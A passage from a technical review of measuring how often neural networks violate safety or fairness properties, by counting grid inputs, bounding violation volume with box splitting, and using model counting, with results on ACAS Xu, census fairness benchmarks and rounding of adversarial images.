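The published timings show the same problem with only two inputs. Marzari and colleagues tested three such networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. Their counter took 196 to 234 minutes per network and returned violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%. At their usual three decimal digits, the input square has about a million grid points, and one core could run a network on all of them in under a second. A straight boundary would require very roughly ten thousand verifier calls at this resolution, so the timings suggest each call took about a second.

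The counter did not finish within 24 hours on any network with five or ten inputs, including ACAS Xu. One improvement would be to stop splitting a box once it contains fewer than about a million grid points, and to run the network on those points directly.

### Making each box cheaper

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli kept the splitting but replaced the slow verifier calls. Their program, ProVe_SLR, calculates lower and upper limits for the network's output on a box. If the limits show that all inputs in the box comply with the property or that all violate it, the program doesn't split the box any further. Otherwise, it splits the box.

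How useful this is depends on how tight the limits are. The simplest way to calculate them is interval arithmetic, which carries a smallest and a largest value through every layer, but it treats related values as independent. If x ranges from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x anywhere between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. ProVe_SLR instead carries a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs, so terms like these cancel.

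A ReLU that may be either on or off isn't linear, so it would break this scheme. If its input t ranges from −1 to 3, the program uses the two parallel lines 0.75t and 0.75(t + 1), which bound max(0, t) from below and above over the whole range. In general, if t ranges from ℓ to u, the lines have slope u/(u − ℓ). This technique is called symbolic linear relaxation, which is where the "SLR" comes from.

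The program also runs on a graphics processor, which can handle many boxes of the same generation at once. But storing linear functions instead of single numbers takes about d times as much memory for a network with d inputs.

The table combines the timings from the two papers. In the first three rows, "plain splitting" means the 2023 counter. In the other rows, it means a version with interval arithmetic that handles one box at a time. Neither version succeeded on the ACAS Xu networks.

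| Networks | Inputs | Violation rates | Plain splitting | ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three test networks | 2 | 20.78%, 55.22%, 68.05% | 234, 196 and 210 min | not reported |
| Three test networks | 5 | no exact result | over 24 h each | not reported |
| One test network | 10 | no exact result | over 24 h | not reported |
| Three ACAS Xu networks | 5 | 1.43%, 0.15%, 2.2% | over 24 h each | 8 h 46 min, 12 h 21 min, 4 h 35 min |
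| Three robot controllers | 9 | 27.98%, 20.88%, 25.62% | over 24 h each | 3 h 46 min, 4 h 20 min, 3 h 12 min |
| One robot controller | 13 | 22.13% | over 24 h | 5 h 41 min |

Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli report that ProVe_SLR reduced the average time by 64.3% on ACAS Xu and by about 80% on the robot controllers. They calculated these reductions against the 24-hour limit, which plain splitting exceeded every time, so the actual reductions are larger by an unknown amount.

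Neither the number of violations nor the number of inputs predicts the running time by itself. The ACAS Xu network with the fewest violations took the longest, and the controllers with nine and 13 inputs took less time than most of the networks with five. The controllers are much smaller networks, with 32 or 128 hidden units instead of 300, which probably makes the limits on their outputs tighter.

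To explain why exact counting is hard, the same paper estimates how long plain splitting would take with five inputs, but its estimate is far too low. It assumes 12 rounds of cuts per input, which it says makes 5 × 2¹² = 20,480 boxes and takes about 28 hours at five seconds per box. This adds the numbers of pieces when it should multiply them, because each piece of one input combines with every piece of the others. Cutting each of the five inputs into 2¹² pieces makes 2⁶⁰ boxes, or about 10¹⁸. Even the boxes along a single flat boundary would number about 2⁴⁸, which would take 45 million years at five seconds each. ProVe_SLR can't have examined that many boxes in a few hours.

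It is therefore unclear how exact its results are. The published algorithm treats inputs as continuous and keeps splitting them into boxes until every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. That never happens when the boundary is slanted, so something else must end the splitting, such as a minimum box size. The rates are probably accurate to the digits shown, but they are neither a count on a stated grid nor the exact volume.

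### Inputs that are discrete from the start

Some data already lies on a grid because all of its inputs are discrete. One example is MiniACSIncome, a benchmark that Boetius and colleagues built from United States census records. In it, a network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from inputs such as age, education and weekly working hours. The smallest version has one input, the person's sex, which has two possible values. The version with four inputs has 38,000 possible combinations, and the one with eight has 2.4 billion.

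The fairness property says that the network should predict a high income about as often for the disadvantaged group as for the advantaged one. A common rule requires the disadvantaged group's probability of getting this prediction to be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Checking this requires weighted counting, because some combinations of age, education and working hours are much more common than others. Boetius and colleagues took the weights from a statistical model of the census data.

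They compared trying every combination with their own branch-and-bound program, PV, which splits boxes and calculates limits much as ProVe_SLR does. PV cuts whole-number inputs between values, so ages 18 to 65 become 18 to 41 and 42 to 65. For networks with ten hidden units, trying every combination was faster with up to three variables, when the computer could process all the combinations in one batch. PV was faster from four variables on. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, it solved the versions with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes each but exceeded the one-hour time limit with eight.

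PV had an advantage in this comparison because it could stop as soon as its limits showed whether the network passed the fairness test, while an exact count would have to settle every box. Running the network on all 2.4 billion combinations is also feasible. At the speed Jia and Rinard measured, it would take one core about 18 minutes, plus the time to work out the weights.

Trying every combination takes longer with a larger network, because each run takes longer. PV's running time, however, hardly changed when Boetius and colleagues used networks with up to 10,000 units in one layer, or with ten layers of ten units. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the larger networks were no more accurate on this data and so may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

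### Networks that compute with single bits

Researchers can write a binarized network and its property as a formula over bits, so they can also use a model counter, a general-purpose program that counts a formula's solutions.

Baluta and colleagues did this in 2019 with a tool called NPAQ. The translation needs many auxiliary variables for intermediate results, and a careless translation could cause the same input to be counted several times. They therefore proved that their translation preserves the count when only the values of the input variables are counted. They tested 84 networks with one to three internal layers of 50 to 200 units and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. From these they made 1,056 formulas, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of them within 24 hours. Its counts are estimates that are correct to within a chosen factor with a chosen probability.

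*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses binary decision diagrams to get exact counts. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that checks one bit at each step and ends at "violation" or "no violation". Different paths can merge, so a small diagram can represent an enormous number of inputs.

Consider a hidden unit that switches on when at least two of its three input bits are 1. The diagram needs four nodes:

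- The first node checks the first bit.
- If that bit was 1, a second node checks whether the second bit is 1 too, which settles the matter.
- If the first bit was 0, a third node checks whether the second bit is 1, since otherwise the total can't reach two.
- If exactly one of the first two bits was 1, both paths lead to the same fourth node, which checks the last bit.

To count, we work backwards from 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", giving each node the average of the values at its two exits. The fourth node gets 1/2, the second 3/4, the third 1/4 and the first 1/2, so half of the eight inputs switch the unit on.

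The same construction for "at least 50 of 100 bits" has 2,550 nodes but represents about 7 × 10²⁹ inputs. The computation needed for the count depends on the number of nodes, not the number of inputs. Combining the diagrams of all the units into one for the whole network is the difficult part, because the combined diagram can become very large. Its size also depends on the order in which it checks the bits, and finding the best order is NP-hard.

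Zhang and colleagues produced exact counts for networks with up to 784 inputs, four internal blocks and 200 hidden units. An earlier method that also used decision diagrams was limited to networks with about 64 inputs and five hidden units. Their tool was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ, even though NPAQ only estimates the count.

These exact counts cover a chosen input region, such as all images that differ from a given black-and-white image in at most a few pixels. If at most three of the 784 pixels may change, there are about 80 million images, and a computer could try them all. If up to five may change, there are about 2.4 trillion, so a compact diagram becomes much more useful.

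Yang and colleagues returned to approximate counting in 2025 and added certificates that a separate program can check. Each certificate contains the solutions the solver listed and a proof that it missed none. They built the network's threshold rule directly into the solver instead of translating it into many small clauses. With a limit of 5,000 seconds for each tool, the new tool produced and checked results for 827 of 960 robustness queries from the benchmark of Baluta and colleagues, compared with 41 for the previous certified method. While working on the certificates, they also found a bug in their solver that had caused incorrect deductions.

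The certified numbers are quite loose. With the settings used, an estimate should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with a probability of at least 80%. If two networks' true counts differ by less than a factor of 3.24, their estimates could be in the wrong order even if both are within that tolerance.

Yang and colleagues also ran two exact counters on the 960 queries. Ganak, which works on ordinary logical formulas, solved 424 of them, and PBCount, which accepts sums of bits directly, solved none. Exact counting therefore succeeded on fewer than half of the queries, even though the networks were small compared with ordinary image classifiers.

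### Rounding the inputs before the network sees them

Engineers can change the system so that simple counting works. Jia and Rinard proposed this for ACAS Xu in 2021. The system's designers had calculated a two-gigabyte table of recommended manoeuvres, then trained 45 networks to imitate it in 2.4 megabytes. Jia and Rinard suggest rounding every input to the nearest value in the original table before the network receives it, so that the network has only finitely many different inputs.

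They use 32 values for the distance to the other aircraft, 41 for each of two angles, and four for each of two speeds. This makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 combinations. Running the smaller of their two networks on all of them took the 0.384 seconds mentioned above. The larger network, which has seven hidden layers of 100 units, took 0.866 seconds. The outputs can then be stored and used to check any number of properties.

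For one property that takes verifiers especially long to check, only 60 combinations were relevant, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. The verifier ReluVal needed 0.622 seconds for the smaller network without rounding and 171 seconds for the larger one.

Jia and Rinard only checked whether violations exist, but the same loop could count them and measure their exact volume. All real inputs that round to the same combination form a box and produce the same output, so the violating region is a union of known boxes. The distances in the table, like floating-point numbers, are unevenly spaced, so to measure volume the loop would have to weight each violating combination by the size of its box.

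The 60 combinations are the table entries inside the input region, but inputs at the region's edge can round to entries outside it. For example, one of the angles ranges from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and −0.4 rounds to −0.471. A complete check would have to include such entries as well, and a volume calculation would include only the part of each box that lies inside the region.

Rounding added about 2% to the running time. Its effect on the quality of the advice is harder to assess. The two networks' advice matched the table at 96.87% and 98.54% of its entries, but rounding changes nothing at those entries, so these figures measure only how well the networks reproduce the table. For inputs in between, Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations in which advice from the nearest table entry worked well. The rounding is fairly coarse, with angles 9° apart. It can change an angle by up to 4.5°,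 which shifts the other aircraft sideways by about 4,400 feet at a distance of 56,000 feet.

These experiments are also limited as evidence about ACAS Xu itself. The original training data is not public, so Jia and Rinard trained their own networks on a table they generated with a modified open-source program. Most of the standard properties involve speeds outside that table's range.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied rounding to the original networks to answer a more important question, whether the aircraft can collide when the system steers it second by second. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft and the system's last instruction. From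 each group, they worked backwards one second at a time. At every step, they ran the networks on the rounded situations to find those in which the system would have given the instruction that led to the next step. If this traced a near-collision back to a moment when the intruder was still out of range, the system was unsafe.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed some of the cases without rounding, and the aircraft still came dangerously close. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turned it back. Random simulation found these problems much less often. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, an average of 17 were unsafe when the aircraft were at equal altitude, and an average of 0.07 when they were also approaching each other vertically.

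Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe with finer rounding and the controlled aircraft's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It does not extend to the original system, which can respond differently to two situations that the rounded system treats as the same.

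## How is the volume found without a grid?

A ReLU network splits its input space into regions on which it is linear, so the violating inputs within each region form a polytope. Adding up the polytopes' volumes gives the exact volume of the violating region. This is practical for small networks, but larger ones have too many linear regions. For those, researchers cut the input region into boxes and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the volume. With five inputs, the two bounds can come within one percentage point of each other in an hour.

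### Adding up the linear regions

A network with two hidden units is small enough to work out by hand. Take the output

f = 0.6 − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

on the unit square, where an output below 0 is a violation. The first hidden unit switches on above the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the second below the line x₁ = x₂. These lines are the diagonals of the square, so the network has four triangular linear regions.

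| Active hidden units | Output | Violating inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | none | 0 |
| First only | 1.6 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Second only | 0.6 − x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ > 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Both | 1.6 − 2x₁ | x₁ > 0.8 | 0.16 |

In the second row, for example, the violating inputs form a triangle with corners at (0.6, 1), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). Its base is 0.4 and its height is 0.2, so its area is 0.04. The total is 0.24, so the violation rate by volume is exactly 24%.

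For a larger network, a computer has to find the regions first. The algorithm in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) starts from any input and records which hidden units it activates. This gives one linear inequality per unit, and together the inequalities describe the region around the input. The algorithm then reverses one inequality at a time and uses linear programming to check whether any input satisfies the new set. If one does, a neighbouring region lies across that boundary. The algorithm repeats this from each new region until it has reached them all. In a deep network, the inequalities for later layers depend on which earlier units are active, so the algorithm goes through the layers in order.

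There are often far fewer regions than conceivable activation patterns. One of Xu and colleagues' networks had two inputs and a single layer of 20 hidden units, which have about a million on/off patterns, but it had only 91 linear regions in the square they examined. Another network, with layers of ten and five units, had 32,768 possible patterns and 41 regions. Xu and colleagues use the list of regions to check properties, but one could also compute a volume for each region.

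To measure the volume, a program has to keep track of which inputs lead to each piece of the output set, as well as find the set itself. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, send the whole input region through the network layer by layer and treat up to 2ⁿ cases separately for a layer of n units. This gives the exact set of outputs, but the size of that set can't be used as a violation rate, because many inputs may share one output. In the example above, a quarter of the square produces the single output 0.6.

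The polytope volumes themselves also become harder to compute as the number of inputs grows. The usual method cuts each polytope into simplices. A simplex with corners v₀ to v_d has the volume

|det(v₁ − v₀, …, v_d − v₀)| / d!

The volume of one simplex is quick to calculate, but there may be very many simplices. The simplest way to cut up a cube makes one simplex for each ordering of the inputs, which is 120 with five inputs and 3.6 million with ten. For a cube, one can multiply the side lengths instead, but there is no such shortcut for a polytope with hundreds of slanted sides.

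### Weighted model integration

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, use a more general form of the same sum. They write the network as a logical formula with linear constraints. A hidden unit with weights w and constant b becomes the statement

h = w·x + b, and if h > 0 then y = h, otherwise y = 0

The full formula joins the statements for all units with the input region and the condition on the output. Each condition such as h > 0 is either true or false. Once a solver has chosen a truth value for every condition, only linear inequalities remain, and these describe a polytope. Weighted model integration adds up one integral per polytope:

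Σ ∫ w(x) dx

The sum runs over all consistent choices of truth values, and w(x) is now a weight for each input. If the weight is 1 everywhere, each integral is a volume, and the example gives 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 again. If the weight is a probability density, the sum is the probability of a violation. For example, if large values of x₁ are more common, with density 2x₁, the integrals are 0.064, 0.064 and 0.291, so the probability of a violation is 41.9% instead of 24%.

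The formula can also contain true-or-false variables, so the method works for systems with both discrete and continuous inputs. Morettin and colleagues showed this with a small income classifier. Its inputs were weekly hours, years of experience and hourly wage, and their model of the population also included each person's sex. They computed exact values for several properties during training. One version of the network reached 90% accuracy, but on 20% of the input domain by volume it broke a rule that predicted income should rise with a certain input. When women were underpaid in the training data, the network learned to treat them worse even though sex was not one of its inputs.

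The exact computation is slow even for modest networks. Morettin and colleagues tested one with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units on a 28-core machine. For each of 100 test points, they checked whether more than 10% of the inputs within a distance ε, weighted by how common they were, were classified differently from the point. With ε = 0.1, this took an average of 276 seconds per point. The average fell to 71 seconds when the program first identified hidden units that couldn't switch on or off within that distance, because this leaves fewer polytopes. With ε = 0.2, the 12 points that exceeded the 10% limit took 84 minutes each. Working through the polytopes in a better order and stopping once the total passed 10% reduced this to 46 minutes.

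For comparison, a single core could run a larger network on a billion grid points in about seven minutes. With three inputs, the exact volume therefore takes much more computation than a fine grid count, but the exact volume has no grid error and can't miss a thin violating region.

Morettin and colleagues attribute the amount of computation to the number of polytopes and the difficulty of integrating over each one. Adding hidden units mainly increases the number of polytopes, while adding inputs mainly makes the integrals harder. Even approximating a polytope's volume with a guaranteed error bound is NP-hard when the number of inputs can grow. Efficient randomised methods for convex volumes avoid this difficulty only because they allow a small chance that the error exceeds the bound.

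### Lower and upper bounds from boxes

An engineer rarely needs the exact volume. If a standard requires a violation rate below 1%, it is enough to prove that the rate meets that limit, and boxes can do this by giving lower and upper bounds on the rate. The lower bound is the total volume of the boxes in which every input violates the property. The upper bound starts at 100% and falls by the volume of each box in which every input complies. The gap between the bounds is the total volume of the undecided boxes.

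The table shows the result for the network with two hidden units, with the unit square cut into equal smaller squares.

| Side of each square | All inputs violate | All inputs comply | Undecided | Bounds on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0% to 37.5% |
| 1/8 | 10 | 42 | 12 | 15.6% to 34.4% |
| 1/16 | 54 | 180 | 22 | 21.1% to 29.7% |

The true rate of 24% is always between the bounds, and halving the sides of the squares roughly halves the gap. The gap never reaches zero, so the box-splitting counter from the previous section would run forever on this network. But squares with sides of 1/8 are already small enough to prove that the rate is below 35%.

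As with exact counting, the work grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the sides of the boxes multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 16 with five inputs and about 256 with nine.

### Branch and bound, step by step

Boetius and colleagues use such bounds in PV, the program they also applied to the census data. To bound the probability of a violation, it does the following:

1. Start with the whole input region as one undecided box, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
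2. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability, because settling them would narrow the gap most. If all inputs are equally likely, these are the largest boxes.
3. Calculate limits on the output in each selected box. PV does this with CROWN, a method that uses linear functions of the inputs much as ProVe_SLR does.
4. If the limits show that every input in a box violates the property, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If they show that every input complies, subtract it from the upper bound.
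5. Report the new bounds, and stop if they answer the question.
6. Cut each selected box that is still undecided in two along one input, and return to step 2.

Boxes are convenient because their probabilities are easy to calculate. If the inputs are independent, the program multiplies one probability per input. The inputs can also have an unlimited range. PV first cuts such an input at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the outermost box is too improbable to matter.

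The choice of distribution can change the verdict. Boetius and colleagues ran PV on an older set of 18 fairness problems in which the distributions of age and years of education had no limits, so even negative ages had some probability. PV found the networks fair in all 18. When the researchers restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, three verdicts changed to unfair and one problem exceeded the 15-minute limit.

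### When do the bounds converge?

The convergence proof by Boetius and colleagues requires that

P[g(x) = 0] = 0

where g(x) is the network's output minus the threshold for a violation. For a ReLU network with uniformly distributed inputs, this condition fails only if the output equals the threshold throughout a region with positive volume. The proof also requires the limits on the output to become exact as a box shrinks to a point. The program must keep cutting along every input and must eventually return to every undecided box that has positive probability.

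At any input off the boundary, the output differs from the threshold by some margin. Once the box around that input is small enough, the limits on the output are tighter than the margin, and the program can decide the box. Only the boundary stays undecided forever. The boundary has zero probability, so the gap shrinks towards zero even if there are undecided boxes at every stage. An exact box counter, however, can't finish until no undecided boxes remain.

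Without the condition, the bounds may never tighten, as a contrived network shows. Its input ranges from 0 to 1, its output is max(0, x) − max(0, x), which is always 0, and an output of at most 0 is a violation. Every input therefore violates the property. But interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, so it can never rule out a positive output, and the bounds stay at 0% and 100%. CROWN avoids the problem here because its linear functions cancel. As a general remedy, Boetius and colleagues suggest moving the threshold slightly. A network has only finitely many flat pieces, so some threshold very close to the original will avoid them all.

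The completeness theorem concerns questions such as whether the violation rate is below 1%. It guarantees an answer in finite time if the boundary condition holds and the rate is not exactly 1%. For the network with two hidden units, PV could prove that the rate is below 24.1%, but never determine whether it is below 24%.

The theorem doesn't cover the version of PV used in the experiments. That version cuts each box along the input that seems likely to improve the limits most, so it could in principle go forever without cutting along one of the inputs. A variant that regularly cuts the longest side meets the theorem's conditions and was about as fast.

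### Results on ACAS Xu

Boetius and colleagues tested their bounds on the rule about distant, slow intruders, using the three networks that Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli had measured with ProVe_SLR.

| ACAS Xu network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
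| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

ProVe_SLR needed 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network on a modern computer with a graphics processor. PV ran on a desktop with a ten-year-old processor model and no graphics processor. After an hour, its intervals for the three networks no longer overlapped, which proves that network 4,9 has the lowest violation rate and network 5,8 the highest, so an engineer could choose between them without knowing the exact rates.

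The bounds also provide an independent check on ProVe_SLR, whose published description doesn't make clear how its splitting ends. All three of its rates lie within the bounds, so none is wrong by more than about 0.4 percentage points, but the bounds are too wide to confirm the second decimal. Between one minute and one hour, the gap between the bounds for networks 4,3 and 5,8 shrank by a factor of 2.6. This fits the rule that, with five inputs, halving the gap takes about 16 times as much work. If the trend continued, reducing the gap for network 4,3 to 0.01 points would take this desktop about 1,800 years, and would take a computer a thousand times faster almost two years.

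A guarantee that holds only with high probability is often faster to compute. ε-ProVe, a sampling method from the Verona group, calculates an upper bound with 99.9% confidence. Boetius and colleagues compared it with their own program, PV, on all 36 networks to which the rule applies. PV found a tighter bound in less time on 13 of them, but ε-ProVe often did better when violations were rare. For network 3,2, ε-ProVe's upper bound was 0.00% after one second, while PV's was still 1.15% after a minute.

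They also repeated a case study from SpaceScanner, a tool that Converse and colleagues published in 2020. SpaceScanner divides the input region into polytopes, as the exact method does. For each of 25 situations, the task was to vary two of the five inputs of one ACAS Xu network by up to 5% of their range and bound the probability of each of the five possible manoeuvres. PV took 21 seconds per problem on average, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. Converse and colleagues had reported an average of 33 minutes on a more powerful server.

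The two averages come from different situations because Boetius and colleagues had to choose theirs at random, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 90 times. However, only two inputs vary in this task, so one processor core could run the network on a million grid points in about half a second. The extra time provides a proof rather than a better estimate.

### Choosing better places to cut

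A program that always cuts boxes in half wastes many cuts far from the boundary. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random samples to decide where to cut. The method runs the network on inputs from the most probable undecided box and mostly keeps those whose outputs lie close to the threshold. From these it builds a regression tree, a flowchart that splits the box along one input at a time so that the outputs within each part are similar. CROWN then checks every part. An unlucky sample can lead to poor cuts but not to wrong bounds, because only CROWN can settle a box.

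The inputs in Li and colleagues' experiments follow normal distributions, so the results are probabilities rather than plain volumes. On nine ACAS Xu networks, their program's bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. ProbStar, an earlier tool that follows the linear regions and drops very improbable pieces, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points after 145 to 747 seconds on an ordinary processor. Li and colleagues' program was also faster when neither tool ran in parallel.

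The program can provably reduce the gap below any chosen value, but in the experiments it stopped once no undecided box had a probability above 0.00001. At least 7,600 undecided boxes therefore remained for the network with the gap of 7.6 points.

Li and colleagues also report that basic branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. Their version always halves the longest side, unlike the one Boetius and colleagues ran. Boetius and colleagues had obtained bounds 0.5 to 5.2 points apart after one minute on eight of the same networks, a smaller gap in every case than Li and colleagues got. The input distributions differ, so this doesn't show which program is better, but the timeouts are weak evidence against PV.

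When a network has more inputs, the bounds can still be too far apart to narrow down the violation rate much. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 hidden units, Li and colleagues' bounds were between 8 and 65 points apart, and ProbStar's were between 36 and 83 points apart.

Unlike polytopes, boxes also work for networks without linear regions. Li and colleagues trained copies of the nine ACAS Xu networks with the smooth function tanh in place of the ReLU. These copies have no linear regions to add up, but CROWN can still bound their output on a box. The gaps were between 1.4 and 7.8 points, about the same as before.

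### Rounding errors in the solver

Rounding errors can make a proved bound wrong. Boetius and colleagues note that a practical program must allow for these floating-point errors, but theirs does not yet do so. A box that contains a few compliant inputs can therefore appear to contain only violations. This can happen only when the calculated limits are extremely close to the threshold, so it usually has little effect on the rate.

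Adding up many small boxes can cause a larger error. Suppose the lower bound has reached 0.5 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the program adds a million boxes with a probability of 0.00000004 each. Neighbouring floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so each addition is rounded up to that amount. The lower bound ends at about 0.56 when it should be 0.54. If the true probability is 0.55, the lower bound is false even though the program reports it as proved. In 64-bit arithmetic, the total error would be less than a billionth.

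A program can prevent both errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This makes the bounds slightly wider, but they stay valid for the real-number model of the network.

To cover the deployed network as well, the program needs the safety margin δ described earlier, which allows for the network's own rounding error. Inputs whose exact outputs lie within that margin stay undecided no matter how small the boxes get, so the gap can't shrink below their total volume. For the network with two hidden units and a rounding error of at most a millionth, that volume is about 0.00014% of the square.

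## Which formulation fits which system?

The right formulation depends on which inputs can reach the network. If they form a known finite set, as ordinary digital images do, the right measure is a count of the inputs that break the rule. If they vary continuously, volume is usually better. Engineers can also make the system round its inputs to values they have chosen, and then count how many of those values break the rule.

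### The case for counting

A digital machine can receive only finitely many different inputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) includes this in its definition of a deployed network, which accepts only the numbers that its environment can represent. The violations among these inputs can therefore be counted exactly. Anyone can check the count by running the network on the listed violations, each of which is an input the system could receive.

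Solvers for discrete problems can search this set directly. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) describes a formulation in which each input xᵢ, between 0 and 1, is tied to a whole number yᵢ between 0 and q by

yᵢ = q · xᵢ

With q = 255, this describes the brightness levels of a digital image, so the solver can return only valid images. It searches for the permitted image that most favours a wrong class.

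All this depends on using the right grid. A grid with two decimal digits also gives a definite whole number, but that number isn't useful if the system's real inputs are different. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification questions, didn't let users state what type of number an input was. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, May 2026) sets out a new version that requires a type, such as float32 or int32. But a type allows many more values than occur. Declaring a pixel as float32 allows about a billion values between 0 and 1, when only 256 are possible. A user could list the permitted values, but that would take 200,704 equations for an image of 784 pixels.

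### The case for volume

Volume doesn't depend on a choice of grid spacing. It is also the same whether a rule forbids outputs "below 0" or "at most 0", unless the output is exactly 0 throughout a region with positive volume. On a grid, switching between these two rules changed the count for the diagonal strip by about a fifth.

Volume is also useful for rules that no network can satisfy everywhere. Suppose a rule requires that small changes to an input never change its class. Every continuous classifier with a boundary between two classes breaks this rule near the boundary, so a decision verifier will always return SAT. Morettin and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring probability instead. In their framework, a requirement includes a distribution over the inputs, which is uniform only if nothing better is available.

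But volume involves an arbitrary choice too, because it depends on the coordinates. Replacing positions with distances and angles changes the rate, although changing the unit of an input doesn't. ACAS Xu receives the distance to the intruder, up to 60,760 feet, and the angle to it. The nearer half of that range makes up 50% of the volume in these coordinates but only 25% of the possible horizontal positions, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

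### Choosing the input values by design

The third approach is the input rounding that Jia and Rinard proposed for ACAS Xu. If q is the rounding step and f the network, the system computes f(q(x)), and the only inputs that reach the network are

{q(x) : x lies in the input region}

When engineers design a system to round its inputs to a fixed set of points, a count over those points describes the system exactly. Bak and Tran suggest that this method could be attractive for certification, since a system with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

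Rounding can take little computation. The 32 distances that Jia and Rinard use are unevenly spaced, but the gaps between them are all multiples of 5 feet, so their program divides the measured distance by 5 and looks up the nearest permitted value in a list.

Checking every grid point is practical only for systems with few inputs. Adding one input with 41 values would lengthen Jia and Rinard's check from 0.4 to 16 seconds, and adding five would lengthen it to about 17 months. Engineers also have to show that the system still does its job well with rounded inputs.

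### Images with 256 brightness levels

Each pixel can take only 256 levels, and rescaling them before they reach the network doesn't change the count. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists several common conversions, such as i/255 − 0.5 and 2i/255 − 1 for level i.

The volume also includes images that no 8-bit file can store, and this can change the rate considerably. Take a medium-grey image of 784 pixels, and let each pixel become up to one level darker or lighter. Suppose the network misclassifies the image when the changes add up to more than 60 levels. It then misclassifies about 0.41% of the valid images but only 0.01% of the volume. Large totals are rarer in the volume because real-valued changes to a pixel average half a level, whereas two thirds of the valid changes are a full level. The general error bound R · d · h is too loose to be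 useful here, because even for a network with one linear region, over the full range of brightness, it allows an error of more than 300 percentage points.

The same problem occurs in practice with adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Most programs that create them search among real-valued images, so the results have to be rounded before they can be saved. Bu and colleagues tested 20 such programs, including some verifiers, and 14 of them lost at least some of their successes through rounding.

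| Program | Success rate before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| Planet (verifier) | 100% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 10% |
| MIPVerify (verifier) | 42% | 0% |

The programs attacked different networks and images, so the table doesn't rank them. BIM lost nothing because it changes pixels by whole levels. FGSM's small loss disappeared when Bu and colleagues changed its step from 0.3 (76.5 levels) to exactly 76 levels.

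Attacks that look for the smallest possible change are easier to undo by rounding, because they stop just past the boundary between two classes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner noted that rounding rarely mattered for an attack that changed pixels by 10%, but that they couldn't ignore it for their own much smaller changes. They repaired rounded images by changing one pixel at a time, and counted an attack as successful only if the final image was valid. *DMS* (2024) proposes choosing the direction of rounding with the network's gradient, which shows how its output responds to each pixel.

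If an adversarial image stops working after rounding, that doesn't show that the network is safe on valid images. Bu and colleagues also wrote an attack that searches only whole-number images, and it succeeded almost every time. When a verifier searches over the reals, a SAT result may not correspond to any valid image, but UNSAT still rules out violations on all valid images, apart from those caused by the network's own rounding errors.

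### Records with categories and whole numbers

A personal record might contain an age in years, a yes/no answer and an occupation, each limited to certain permitted values. If the yes/no answer is coded as 0 or 1, measuring by volume also includes inputs where it is 0.4, which no real record contains. A network that broke a rule only when this answer was between 0.1 and 0.9 would have a violation rate of 80% by volume, even though it would never break the rule on a real record.

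The opposite error, measuring volume when the inputs are discrete, is worse. The networks that Sälzer and Lange built from logical formulas break their rule only at certain combinations of 0s and 1s. These violations have zero volume, but for a system whose fields are all yes/no answers, they are records it could receive.

A simple grid can be wrong too. Engineers often code an occupation with three categories as three inputs, with exactly one set to 1 and the others to 0. The 0/1 grid for these inputs has eight points, but only three represent an occupation, so a count has to require that the inputs add up to 1. It should also exclude impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and it needs weights if the rate is meant to describe a population.

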